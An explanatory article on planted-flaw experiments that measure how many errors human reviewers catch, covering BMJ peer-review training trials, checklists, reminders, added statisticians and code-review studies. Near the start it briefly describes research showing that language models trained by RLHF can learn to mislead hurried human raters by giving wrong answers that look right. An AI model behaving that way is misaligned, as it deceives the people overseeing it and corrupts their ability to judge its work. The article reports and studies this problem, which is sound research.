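# How often human reviewers catch planted flaws, and which review methods help

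## How planted-flaw experiments measure detection

In a planted-flaw experiment, researchers deliberately put errors into a piece of work, give it to reviewers, and count how many of the errors the reviewers report. Medical journals have tested their referees this way, and software engineers have tested the colleagues who read their code. More recently, AI researchers have begun to test the people who judge the output of language models. They all want to know how reliable reviews are, and whether clearer instructions, more time, a second reader, or help from an AI system would catch more errors.

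The idea resembles an older method of counting wild animals. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist catches some, tags them, puts them back, and checks what share of the next catch is tagged. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with applying a version of this to programs by adding known errors and seeing what share of them the debuggers find. McConnell (1997) works through a case in *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*. A company plants 50 errors in a program, and its testers report 31 of them along with 600 natural errors, which the programmers made by accident. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the testers have also found 31/50 of the natural errors, so the program began with about 970 natural errors (600 × 50/31), and about 370 remain. That estimate helps a company decide whether to release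 the program, but someone studying reviewers is interested in the share of planted errors found, 31 out of 50.

Reviewers' verdicts are also used to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs. Developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model to get high predicted ratings. If raters approve a wrong answer because it looks right, the training favours more answers like it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, therefore distinguish between whether an output is correct, which is what developers want, whether a person short of time approves it, and what rating the reward model predicts, which is what developers train on.

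### Why plant errors at all

In ordinary work nobody knows how many flaws a reviewer missed. An editor who receives a report with four objections can check those four, but can't tell whether there should have been nine. A short report could mean that the paper is good or that the reviewer was careless. A second reviewer helps only partly, since both may have missed the same flaw. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, a test of AI review tools on psychology papers, Litvak (2026) considered using human reviews as the standard but decided against it because their quality varies so much.

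Planting flaws also makes scoring less subjective. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked paid programmers to judge written reviews of code. The programmers often disagreed about which of two reviews was better, but they agreed much more on whether a review mentioned a specific bug described to them beforehand.

Researchers can also get a reference answer, the verdict they treat as correct when scoring a reviewer, without planting flaws. Wen and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions that three to five people had answered without a time limit, and programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, so they could identify errors that a model had made on its own. This works only where tests or unhurried reading can show whether an answer is right, and there is no test for much of what reviewers look at, such as the design of a clinical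 trial.

### A study from start to finish

Researchers start with work they believe is sound. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) used three published reports of randomised trials to test reviewers at the BMJ, a medical journal. Researchers can also use a program that passes all its tests. Soundness matters for counting false objections, because an objection that matches no planted flaw may be correct if the paper has flaws of its own. Litvak's ten papers had such flaws, which no one had catalogued, so the study could count catches but not false objections.

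Flaws can be written by people or generated by software. One of the BMJ researchers made the test papers. OpenAI's contractors edited bugs into programs that a model had written, and recorded each bug as if they had caught it in review. Software researchers often use a program that makes one small mechanical change, such as swapping an operator, and call the result a mutant. Others ask a language model for a plausible mistake. A flaw can also be an omission. Litvak deleted the sentence in one paper that explained how the main outcome was calculated, which a careful reader should notice is missing. The number of flaws also varies. Schroter and colleagues put 14 into each paper. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) made three faulty copies of each paper with at most four flaws in each copy, which they thought closer to what a reviewer meets in real life.

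Researchers then check that the flaws are real. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, a study of programming students, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) had a model write five faulty variants of a correct program and kept the first one that ran but failed the tests. A failed test is good evidence of a bug, but not proof. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) collected 120 chip-design modules that failed their tests and found on inspection that six were correct and had failed because of quirks in the simulator. AI reviewers had correctly passed those six, which made up half of the bugs they appeared to miss.

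The flaws must also be findable, so the work has to contain some clue. Some of the edits in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changed a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results, and a reader who compares the two can see the problem. But flaws that everybody finds cannot separate good reviewers from bad ones. Litvak threw out a first set for that reason, and OpenAI's contractors checked their bugs against an AI reviewer to make sure that it sometimes missed them.

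To compare two review methods, researchers randomly assign reviewers to them so that neither group starts out more skilled. They also hide where the work came from. Schroter and colleagues removed the authors' names and changed the titles, since a reviewer who finds the original article can compare the two versions. Reviewers who know they are in a study may try harder than usual or put in less effort. Either would change the detection rate, but it should do so in every group, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the rate itself.

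Finally, two people who do not know which group a reviewer was in usually mark which of the listed flaws the report mentions. They need a rule for whether to count vague remarks, such as "the statistics seem weak" when the planted flaw is a wrong denominator. Scoring only the verdict, though it looks easier, can give credit to a reviewer who rejects a faulty program for an imaginary reason. Mahmud therefore also had the reviewers' explanations checked against the actual defect.

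### Detection, misses and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of known flaws that a reviewer reports, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer does not report. When a reviewer judges a whole answer or program, the miss rate is the share of wrong items that the reviewer accepts. A false alarm is a report of a flaw that does not exist.

The literature uses "false positive" for opposite mistakes. Wen and colleagues treat "this answer is correct" as the positive verdict, so their false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people approve, or the miss rate. Zubeldia and colleagues treat "there is an error here" as the positive verdict, so their false positives are false alarms. A reader who assumes both papers use the same definition will mistake a reviewer who approves too much for one who objects too much. Mahmud's terms, "false acceptance" and "false rejection",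 avoid this confusion.

A detection rate means little without the number of false alarms that came with it. Suppose 100 programs go to review and 20 of them contain a flaw. The prevalence, which is the share of reviewed items with a flaw, is 20%. Three hypothetical reviewers might get these results.

| Reviewer | Flawed programs rejected, of 20 | Sound programs rejected, of 80 | Share of rejections that are right |
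|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 14 (70%) | 8 (10%) | 64% |
| Rejects everything | 20 (100%) | 80 (100%) | 20% |
| Tosses a coin | 10 (50%) | 40 (50%) | 20% |

The reviewer who never opened a file has the highest detection rate of the three, and the coin-tosser detects half the flaws. Only the careful reader rejects flawed programs more often than sound ones. The difference between those two rejection rates is 60 percentage points for the careful reader and zero for the others, and this difference is the evidence that any reviewing took place.

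The last column depends on prevalence too. If only 2 of the 100 programs had a flaw and the careful reader worked exactly as before, about one rejection in eight would be right. (People may also read differently when flaws are rare, which is a separate effect.)

False alarms are harder to measure when a reviewer writes a free report, because a paper has no fixed number of sound places to divide by. Researchers instead count false objections per report or calculate their share of all objections. Zubeldia and colleagues also gave their AI reviewers a copy of each paper with no planted flaws, but still had to judge every objection to it because a published paper may contain errors of its own. The trade-off from the table also applies to free reports. A reviewer who lists thirty possible problems is more likely to hit a planted one than a reviewer who lists three, and McAleese and colleagues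 found that longer code reviews caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones.

### What several reviewers find together

Suppose each reviewer finds any given flaw with probability *p*, and that one reviewer's success makes another's neither more nor less likely. A flaw escapes all *k* reviewers with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so together they find

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

of the flaws. With *p* = 0.3, two reviewers find 51%, three find 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and ten find 97%. On these numbers mediocre reviewers are a small problem, since a journal can just hire more of them.

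The formula assumes that reviewers find flaws independently, so it overstates how many they find together whenever some flaws are harder than others for everyone. In the extreme case, all three reviewers find the same 30 flaws out of 100, and their combined total is still 30. Real cases fall between this and independence. Suppose half the flaws are fairly visible, so that each reviewer finds 60% of them, and no one can find the other half. Each reviewer still finds 30% overall. Three together find 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, of the visible half, which is 47% of all the flaws, and adding more reviewers can't raise the total above 50%.

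A group's combined detection rate can also be higher than it would be if reviewers caught flaws independently. Three reviewers who each catch 30% of the flaws would together catch 90% if they looked for different things and their finds never overlapped. This is the case for giving reviewers different tasks instead of hiring more people to do the same one.

Pooling reviewers' reports also increases false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of sound programs, independently, at least one of them will object to about 27% of sound programs. An editor can reduce false alarms by acting only on flaws that at least two of the three report. But with *p* = 0.3, the editor would then catch only about 22% of the flaws, fewer than the 30% that one reviewer finds alone.

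The overlap between reviewers can be used to estimate how many flaws they all missed, on the same assumption. In McConnell's example, one group of testers reports 400 defects, another reports 350, and 150 are on both lists. The second group therefore found 37.5% of the first group's defects. If it also found 37.5% of all defects, there are about 933, of which the two groups together have found 600. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* notes that the estimate is too low when some errors are so hard to find that they appear on neither list, and too high when two debuggers use such different techniques that their lists overlap little.

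### Planted flaws and natural errors

The old objection to planting flaws is that they may differ from real ones in difficulty, number or type.

The evidence is mixed on whether planted flaws are easier to catch than real ones, and much depends on who planted them. Mechanical changes tend to be easy to catch. Mahmud had AI reviewers check the same 42 chip designs with two kinds of bug, mechanically planted ones and real ones made by code-writing models. The reviewers missed about three times as many of the real bugs. A planted bug such as a swapped operator shows up as one odd symbol, while these real bugs sit in plausible-looking code. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of AI code reviewers, describes planted bugs as short, familiar and limited to one per sample, and recommends reporting results on planted and real bugs separately.

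People who try to write subtle bugs can make them too subtle. McAleese and colleagues judged their planted bugs more severe and harder for humans to catch than the natural bugs they compared them with. But a human rater had already noticed those natural bugs. Most collections of natural errors have this bias, because they include only errors that someone has found. A planted flaw that looks too hard by comparison may therefore be about as hard as the errors that remain undiscovered.

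An older experiment, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, put single errors into 17 programs that different people had written for the same task. Planted and natural errors were about equally hard to locate overall, but difficulty varied widely within each kind, and planted errors occasionally cancelled out natural ones. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), expert judges could not reliably tell planted bugs from natural ones. This suggests that the planted bugs look realistic, but it does not show whether they are equally hard to find.

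The number of planted flaws matters because reviewers may stop looking once they have found enough to reject a paper. Schroter and colleagues suspected that some of their referees did this. Such a referee scores badly despite having served the editor well, but might have read to the end if the paper had contained only one flaw.

The mix of error types can greatly affect a detection rate. A reviewer who finds 80% of arithmetic slips and 20% of flaws in study design would catch 50% of planted errors if researchers planted equal numbers of each. The same reviewer would catch 26% of natural errors if nine in ten of those were design flaws. Correcting for this difference would require a count of how common each type is in real work. Litvak, who spread the planted errors across categories, notes that no such count exists for psychology papers. In software, *BugPilot* (2025) found that earlier collections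 of machine-made bugs were skewed towards a few types.

Detection rates from different studies cannot be averaged, because some studies plant harder flaws than others. The rate expected by chance also differs. A reviewer guessing at random would detect half of all wrong answers if asked only for a yes or no, but almost none if asked to describe the flaw. One study may count flaws within a paper while another counts whole answers, and reviewers may have had three minutes or three weeks. A comparison within one study, with the same flaws and random assignment, is much more reliable. If reviewers with a checklist find more flaws than reviewers without one, the checklist probably helped with flaws of that kind, even if both groups would have scored quite differently on another set.

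## The BMJ trials: errors inserted into medical papers

In the 1990s two medical journals tested their own referees with planted flaws. The BMJ examined whether reviewers do better work when they cannot see who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, 221 of whom returned a report. Reviewers commented on about two of the eight weaknesses on average, and neither hiding the authors' names nor asking for a signature made a measurable difference to the number found. Richard Smith (1997), then the BMJ's editor, reported in the editorial *Peer review* that nobody found more than five and that 16% found none.

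Most of these reviewers knew they were taking part in a study, but one group did not and received the paper as ordinary work. Its results did not differ significantly from the others', which is some reassurance that reviewers in such experiments behave much as usual. But the groups were small, and Boudreau (2026) notes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that a few dozen reviewers per group may be too few to show a real difference.

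For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fake paper and had reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* assess it. The paper described a fictitious trial of the drug propranolol for migraine and contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. The supposed investigators flipped a coin at midnight to choose the next day's treatment, so everyone treated on the same day got the same thing, and they measured pain on a scale that nobody had validated. The reviewers returned 203 reports, which left out about two thirds of the major errors. According to Lippert, Callaham and Lo (2011), in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the fake paper's conclusions did not follow from its results.

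Boudreau interprets the same data more favorably. Only 15 of the 203 reviewers recommended accepting the paper, so if an editor picked three of them at random, the chance that at least two would want to accept it is about 1.5%. That calculation counts a request for revisions as a vote against the paper, although a revised paper can still be published with its unnoticed errors. The result also depends on the paper having 23 errors. If it had contained only one serious flaw, a reviewer who missed it might have had no reason to object. Boudreau also describes a 2013 investigation in which the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of a fabricated cancer paper with elementary flaws to 304 open-access journals, and 157 accepted it. Bohannon concluded that many of them had hardly examined it.

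Editors can partly tell which reviewers are good at finding flaws. Michael Callaham, one of Baxt's co-authors, compared editors' ratings of reviewers with the number of flaws those reviewers reported in a fictitious manuscript. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many as poorly rated ones. How often a reviewer recommended acceptance was a poor guide to how well they found flaws, so editors can't identify good reviewers simply by choosing those who recommend rejection most often.

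### Nine major errors in each of three papers

The BMJ's next trial tested whether training would raise these numbers. Schroter and colleagues considered 1,256 of the journal's reviewers, of whom just under half were eligible and agreed to take part. They randomly assigned 607 of them to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package made from the workshop's materials, or no training. Everyone reviewed one paper before the training, a second two to three months after it, and a third about six months later.

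All three papers reported randomised trials of ways to organise clinical work, such as how to keep medical records. The researchers chose this subject because it matters in every specialty, so reviewers from any field could judge the papers. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers were unpaid, had three weeks, received the BMJ's standard guidance, and knew that the papers were part of a study. Two researchers counted the major errors that each reviewer reported, and their counts agreed closely. Including the minor errors did not change the results.

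Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) re-examined these reviews in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the errors. These averages are fairly precise because more than 400 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishing and peer review. Individual scores varied a good deal. The standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9, so it was not unusual for a reviewer to find only one error or as many as four.

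The slight rise from paper to paper is poor evidence that reviewers learn with practice. Two of the three groups had received training by the second paper, and weaker reviewers had dropped out. People who reviewed only the first paper found 2.11 major errors in it on average, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. The three papers may also have differed in difficulty.

In all three papers, the error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get which treatment, so that the groups are alike at the start. If a doctor can influence or predict the assignment, healthier patients may end up in one group, and a difference in outcomes may then have nothing to do with the treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers, who also found fewer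 errors overall.

Reviewers did particularly badly on errors about a study's context, possibly because the papers were outside their fields. A reader can often recognise a bad method of randomisation from the methods section alone, but judging a study's context requires some knowledge of the area. Because reviewers catch some kinds of error more often than others, a second reviewer will tend to report the same errors as the first, which limits what an editor gains by adding one.

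### What the training changed

The training did help with the second paper, and the trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejecting it.

| Group | Major errors found in second paper, of 9 | Recommended rejecting second paper | Major errors found in third paper, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 76% | 2.71 |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 92% | 3.37 |
| One-day workshop | 2.96 | 84% | 3.18 |

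Finding one extra error is a large improvement on a score of 2.13, but the trained reviewers still missed about six of the nine. The package did at least as well as the workshop and would be much cheaper for a journal to provide. Its small lead over the workshop may not be real, though. Schroter and colleagues suspected that people who had not used the package skipped the second review, which would leave the more diligent reviewers in that group's average.

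By the third paper the gaps had shrunk from 1.0 and 0.8 errors to about 0.7 and 0.5. They were no longer statistically significant once the researchers had allowed for first-paper scores and the number of comparisons, but the advantage had not clearly gone to zero. Trained reviewers' scores rose a little, although the usual summary, that the effect of training faded within months, makes it sound as though they forgot what they had learned. The untrained group's scores rose more, perhaps because its members had now had some practice, or because those who stayed to the end were keener. An easier third paper would have raised everyone's score. The trial can't separate these explanations.

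The difference in recommendations lasted longer. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, against 74% of the untrained group. Training may have improved the reviewers' judgement or merely made them harsher. The results fit either explanation, because all three papers were bad enough to deserve rejection. Boudreau makes a related criticism of the Baxt study, which could have given some reviewers a version with fewer errors, or none. The trained reviewers' longer lists of errors are better evidence that training improved their reading, but they are hard to interpret without a count of false alarms.

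Extra time does not seem to be the explanation. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, reports that trained reviewers spent about 117 minutes on a review and untrained ones about 109. Schroter and colleagues found no significant difference in time spent.

Schroter and colleagues did not recommend the training to other journals. Before the trial they had decided that an improvement of 0.4 points on a five-point scale of review quality would matter to an editor, but the self-taught group's advantage on the second paper was only 0.29. Cochrane researchers later reviewed the evidence on training and concluded that it may slightly improve the detection of errors. Much longer training may do more. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier observational research in which people with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews,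 although people who choose such training may differ in other ways.

About four in five participants in each training group had thought their reviews would improve. Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017) found a similar gap between confidence and measured results in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a trial with 78 junior doctors at nine American neurology programmes. The doctors were to review five papers, each with ten planted errors, and half had a senior colleague to discuss their reviews with. Those with a mentor felt more strongly that they had come to understand research methods, but they did not do significantly better on a test of statistics and epidemiology or write significantly better reviews. The trial is only indirect evidence about detection, because the researchers did not use the number of planted errors found as an outcome.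 Dropout was also heavy, with only 44 of the 78 doctors reviewing the last paper.

### Reviewers who stop once they have seen enough

All of these counts include only the errors reviewers chose to write down so, as Boudreau points out, they are a lower bound on what the reviewers noticed. A reviewer who has seen enough to reject a paper may well stop listing its errors.

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reviewed one of the BMJ's test papers without knowing that it was a test. She described this in *Peer review not yet sunk* (2015), a letter to Times Higher Education responding to an article in which Smith had cited a BMJ experiment with eight inserted errors. She had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered a fuller list, which they never requested. Greenhalgh was sure that many other busy reviewers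 would have done the same, and thought that the BMJ had reduced reviewing to spotting errors when it ought to be a matter of scholarly judgement.

Smith replied that there was no evidence for the claim about other reviewers and that, as far as he could remember, it was wrong. The BMJ had also run similar studies more than once, and some of the inserted errors were in interpretation. Neither correspondent gave figures for how many reviewers had stopped early. Early stopping would have little effect on the comparison between trained and untrained reviewers, but it could explain why reviewers in the training trial reported only about 30% of the major errors.

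The trial's results allow a partial check of this objection. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had presumably not found enough to condemn the paper, so the objection does not apply to them. On the first paper, they made up 30% of the reviewers who stayed in the trial and 42% of those who later dropped out. If early stopping were the main reason for low scores, these reviewers should have listed more errors than those who recommended rejection, but they listed fewer. They seem to have missed the other errors, or at least to have thought them not worth mentioning in a paper they were willing to let through.

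We can infer much less from this comparison about the reviewers who did recommend rejection. They found more errors, but finding errors leads people to reject papers, so they would probably have higher counts even if every one of them had stopped early. Some may have noticed more errors than they reported.

The training results help a little here. Suppose training made no difference to when reviewers stopped if they were going to reject the second paper anyway. The average gain of one error would then have come entirely from the other 24% of reviewers, the share of the untrained group that did not recommend rejection. Each would have had to report about four extra errors, which is hard to believe when the typical reviewer reported two or three in total. So at least some reviewers who would have rejected the paper anyway listed more errors after training, and early stopping cannot have been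 a fixed habit.

This result can be read in Greenhalgh's favour. The training covered what BMJ editors want from a review as well as how to appraise a trial, so some reviewers may already have been noticing the extra errors and learned only that editors wanted to hear about them. In that case, part of the training effect is better reporting, and the untrained reviewers' scores understate how many errors they noticed.

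Two other features of the trial could have raised or lowered the scores. The papers had more faults than BMJ reviewers normally see, and some reviewers searched the literature and found the published originals. A few of these reviewers concluded that the paper must be good, while others guessed that someone had tampered with it and looked harder. Early stopping probably explains some of the errors left out by reviewers who rejected the papers, though nobody knows how many. It does not explain the errors missed by the large minority who let the papers through.

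### The same errors in a paper with a positive result

Early stopping is much less of a worry when nearly all the reviewers want to publish, as they did in the trial *Testing for the presence of positive-outcome bias in peer review* (Emerson, Warme and colleagues, 2010). The researchers invented a study of whether patients need another 24 hours of antibiotics after joint replacement or spine surgery, and wrote two versions of the paper. The data favoured one of the treatments in one version and showed no clear difference in the other. Both versions had identical methods sections and contained the same five errors in the same places.

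The researchers randomly assigned reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of the two versions. The reviewers knew they might receive a test paper during the year, but nothing on the paper identified it as one. Of the 210 who returned a review, 97% of those with the positive version recommended publication, compared with 80% of those with the no-difference version. On average, reviewers found 0.41 of the five errors (about 8%) in the positive version and 0.85 (about 17%) in the no-difference version.

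Reviewers of the positive version found fewer than one error in ten, and hardly any of them can have stopped looking because they already had enough to reject the paper. The errors were subtle and would take careful reading to find, according to *Journal bias*, a Science News report on the trial, so these rates can't be compared directly with the BMJ's. But they show that reviewers can miss nearly all the errors planted in a paper without having decided to reject it.

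Reviewers may have read less critically when the paper had a clear and useful finding, which would explain the difference between the two versions. Alternatively, they may have noticed the same errors in both versions but mentioned them less often when they wanted to recommend publication. The scores for the methods section favour the first explanation. According to a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, reviewers rated the methods more highly in the positive version, although that section did not differ between the two. Reviewers who had noticed the errors but not mentioned them could still have given the methods a lower score.

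Reviewers favored publishing the positive version much more clearly at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, where 98% recommended it and 71% recommended the other version. At *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, the figures were 97% and 90%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Povl Riis, a former editor of the Danish Medical Journal, told Science News about an older experiment with a similar result. Scandinavian reviewers received a paper in either English or their own language, with the same planted errors. Those who read it in English thought it was stronger and missed more of the errors. Riis saw this as another kind of bias, but errors may also be harder to spot in a second language.

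## Checklists and narrow tasks for peer reviewers

The BMJ's reviewers had to look for anything that might be wrong with a paper. An editor could instead ask a reviewer a few specific questions and require an answer to each. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) tried this with people who had never reviewed a clinical trial.

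The study looked for deficiencies already present in 119 reports of randomised trials, as first submitted to 24 medical journals, instead of planting flaws. Eight questions asked whether the paper gave enough information on a topic, such as how the researchers produced the random sequence or what harms the treatment caused. The topics came from CONSORT, a widely used list of what a trial report should contain. The ninth asked whether the researchers had switched their primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment works. Researchers are supposed to register this outcome in advance, because otherwise they can pick whichever measure came out best.

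Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers, who collect trials and combine their results, supplied the reference answers. They counted an item as incompletely reported only if the gap would really hinder a systematic review. By that standard, 421 of the 1,071 items (nine per paper) were inadequately reported.

The 119 new reviewers were mostly doctors. Each took an online course, with two practice extracts per topic and feedback on the answers, and then checked one paper using an online form called COBPeer. The form split every topic into specific points, and the reviewer answered yes or no to each. For the ninth question, the reviewer had to compare the paper with the trial register. Chauvin and colleagues asked reviewers to finish within 30 minutes but did not time them. They compared the new reviewers' results with the reports that the journals' own reviewers had already written on the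 same papers. Each paper had 2.5 of these reports on average, and a problem counted as detected if it appeared in any of them.

| | New reviewer with the form | Journal's usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Incompletely reported topics detected | 86% | 20% |
| Completely reported topics passed | 61% | 77% |
| Switched outcomes detected | 61% | 11% |
| Unswitched outcomes passed | 77% | 98% |

The second and fourth rows give specificity, the share of sound items that a reviewer does not flag as flawed. The new reviewers found far more flaws but also raised more false alarms.

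The usual reviewers' comments on the eight reporting topics were almost no help in identifying what was missing. They raised 20% of the incomplete topics and 23% of the complete ones. Over all nine questions they classified 5.0 items per paper correctly, while the new reviewers averaged 6.4. A blank report would have scored about 5.5, because most items were adequate. This scoring is harsh on the usual reviewers, who were doing a different job. A referee may have a good reason to ask for more detail on side effects even if the paper meets the reference standard, but the request counts as a false alarm. However, the reference pairs rechecked all 372 false alarms, without knowing which group had raised them, and changed their verdict on only eight.

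The form worked much better for trial registration than for harms. On registration, the new reviewers detected 89% of the gaps and objected to only 5% of the papers that reported it adequately. On harms, they detected 97% of the gaps but also objected to 92% of the papers that reported them adequately. The difference had already appeared in the practice exercises, where everyone answered correctly on registration, compared with 41% on harms. The form's scoring rule probably also contributed to the objections on harms, since a single "no" made the whole topic incomplete, while the reference pairs overlooked minor gaps.

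All of this concerns whether information is present, but a completely reported trial can still be a bad one. The fake propranolol paper reported its midnight coin flips, so a reviewer asked only whether it described its method of randomisation could have ticked "yes".

### What the extra false alarms cost an editor

Suppose an editor has ten papers like these, with 90 items to check, of which about 35 are inadequate. The usual reviewers would flag about 7 of the 35, along with 11 false alarms. New reviewers with the form would flag about 30, along with 20 false alarms. The editor would therefore learn of about 23 more inadequate items, but would also get about 9 more false alarms.

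For missing information, this trade-off looks worthwhile. An author can answer a mistaken request by pointing to the relevant sentence, whereas a gap that nobody mentions will probably be published. The trade-off would look worse if fewer items were inadequate. With only one in ten inadequate, the new reviewers would raise about four false alarms for every real gap.

Switched outcomes need more care, because telling authors that they changed their main outcome comes close to an accusation. Of the 119 papers, 36 had a switch. The new reviewers flagged 22 of these and wrongly flagged 19 others, while the usual reviewers flagged 4 and wrongly flagged 2. An editor who forwarded every flag from the form to authors would be wrong nearly half the time. It would be safer to compare only the flagged papers with the register first. The editor would then check 41 papers instead of 119, but would still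 miss 14 switches.

### Emailing reviewers a reminder

A journal could also tell its existing reviewers what to check. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested this in two randomised trials with seven journals, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. For half the manuscripts, reviewers received an extra email that briefly described the ten most important and poorly reported guideline items and asked them to request anything missing. One trial covered reports of results and the other protocols, the plans that researchers publish before a trial is finished.

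The published articles were hardly any better with the reminder. Reports of results adequately covered 69% of the ten items with it and 67% without it, and protocols covered about 46% in both cases. Speich and colleagues suggested that unpaid reviewers may be unwilling to take on another task, or may know no more about reporting guidelines than authors do. Some may not have noticed the email, which arrived separately from the journal's usual instructions.

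These figures describe what was published, but authors don't always fix the problems that reviewers raise. Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, therefore examined the reviewers' reports on 533 of the manuscripts. The emailed reminder did prompt more requests for clarification. Reviewers who got it asked about 21% of the items, compared with 13% in the other group. The difference was 4 percentage points among manuscripts that were later published, and under 3 points when the researchers counted only requests that authors had satisfied. Authors satisfied about 55% of requests in both groups.

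Ramirez and colleagues concluded that journals should make sure authors respond. That would help, but reviewers also left most of the gaps unmentioned. In the protocol trial, reminded reviewers asked about 21% of the items, and 54% were still inadequate in the published versions. Even if authors had ignored every request, more than half of those gaps would be ones no reviewer had raised in the first round.

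Giving reviewers the relevant facts did no better. In a trial at 13 journals, Jones, Adams and colleagues gave reviewers a sheet showing the primary outcome the authors had registered (*Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*). The published outcome matched a clearly defined, previously registered one in 40% of papers whose reviewers got the sheet and 38% of the others. With only 173 published papers, the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

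Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers ten randomised trials with 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts. These include the reminder trials and tests of workshops, mentoring, a video course and written feedback. The Cochrane researchers had moderate confidence that reminders make little or no difference to how complete published articles are. Training seemed to improve error detection slightly, though this finding rests on the BMJ trial alone, and to have little or no effect on how editors and others rated the reviews. The researchers had low confidence in both findings. Most of the trials were small, and it was unclear whether their measures of review quality were valid, so we don't know how well most kinds of training work.

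### Adding a statistician or a reporting specialist

Journals have had more success when they added a reviewer. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) tested two changes at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. One was to add a statistician to the usual two clinical reviewers. The other was to give the clinical reviewers a checklist, along with references to several others they might prefer. Each manuscript received one change, both or neither. Two raters who did not know which group each paper was in scored it before and after review, giving up to five points for each of 36 aspects of quality.

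Adding a statistician improved papers by an extra 5.5 points, equivalent to raising five or six of the 36 aspects by one point each. Sending reviewers a checklist added only 0.9 points, a result compatible with no effect. The journal had not asked reviewers to return the checklist, so nobody knows how many used it. The papers sent to a statistician also had three reviewers instead of two, so the additional reviewer, rather than statistical expertise, may explain the improvement. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, combined these results with those of a previous trial at the same journal and also found a benefit from adding a statistician, but the two trials together included only 105 manuscripts.

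The same journal then combined the specialist and the checklist. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review on quality*, a trial published in 2011, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues had one senior statistician check all 92 papers against the relevant guidelines and write specific requests, about 13 per paper. This took over an hour for each paper. The journal sent the requests only to authors in one group, where 43% of papers improved in overall quality, compared with 20% in the other group. The average gain, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main result, was a quarter of a point on a five-point scale and could have been due to chance. Authors also followed these requests less closely than those from the ordinary reviewers.

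In *Adherence to reporting guidelines increases the number of citations*, the team later acknowledged that raters in both trials had correctly guessed which papers got the extra review more often than they would have by chance. If the raters favoured those papers, even unconsciously, the true benefit is smaller than the trials measured.

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, found a larger effect at BMJ Open, which also took part in both reminder trials. A PhD student who knew CONSORT well checked eight of its items and listed exactly what each author needed to add, and the editor included these requests in the decision letter. Among the revised papers, the average number of adequately reported items rose from 5.0 to 7.5 with this help and from 5.5 to 5.9 without it. The size of the effect is uncertain because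 only 24 papers entered the trial and journals rejected six of them after review. The check took an average of 87 minutes per paper.

### Why the form did more than the reminder

The contrast between COBPeer's successful form and the unsuccessful email reminder is partly due to the trials' different outcome measures. Chauvin and colleagues counted what reviewers flagged, while Speich and colleagues counted what authors published. A fairer comparison is the share of items that reviewers raised, rightly or wrongly. Reviewers raised 21% of items with the reminder and 13% without it, while those using the form raised 55% and the usual reviewers 20%. The papers and the lists of items differed, but the form still seems to have had a much larger effect.

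The email also named specific items, so the narrowness of the questions can't be the whole explanation. The form broke those items into smaller points, which may have helped. Training may also have helped, since every COBPeer reviewer had some and the reminded reviewers had none. But a full day of training did little for the BMJ's reviewers, and the COBPeer participants got only 60% of their practice answers right on average. It may be easier to train people to answer nine fixed questions than to review in general.

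The new reviewers also had to answer every question and had no other task. These two differences seem more important to me than any single trial's design.

Reviewers could ignore an item in the email, but the form required a yes or no for each one. That may also explain some of the false alarms, because reviewers had to answer even when they were unsure.

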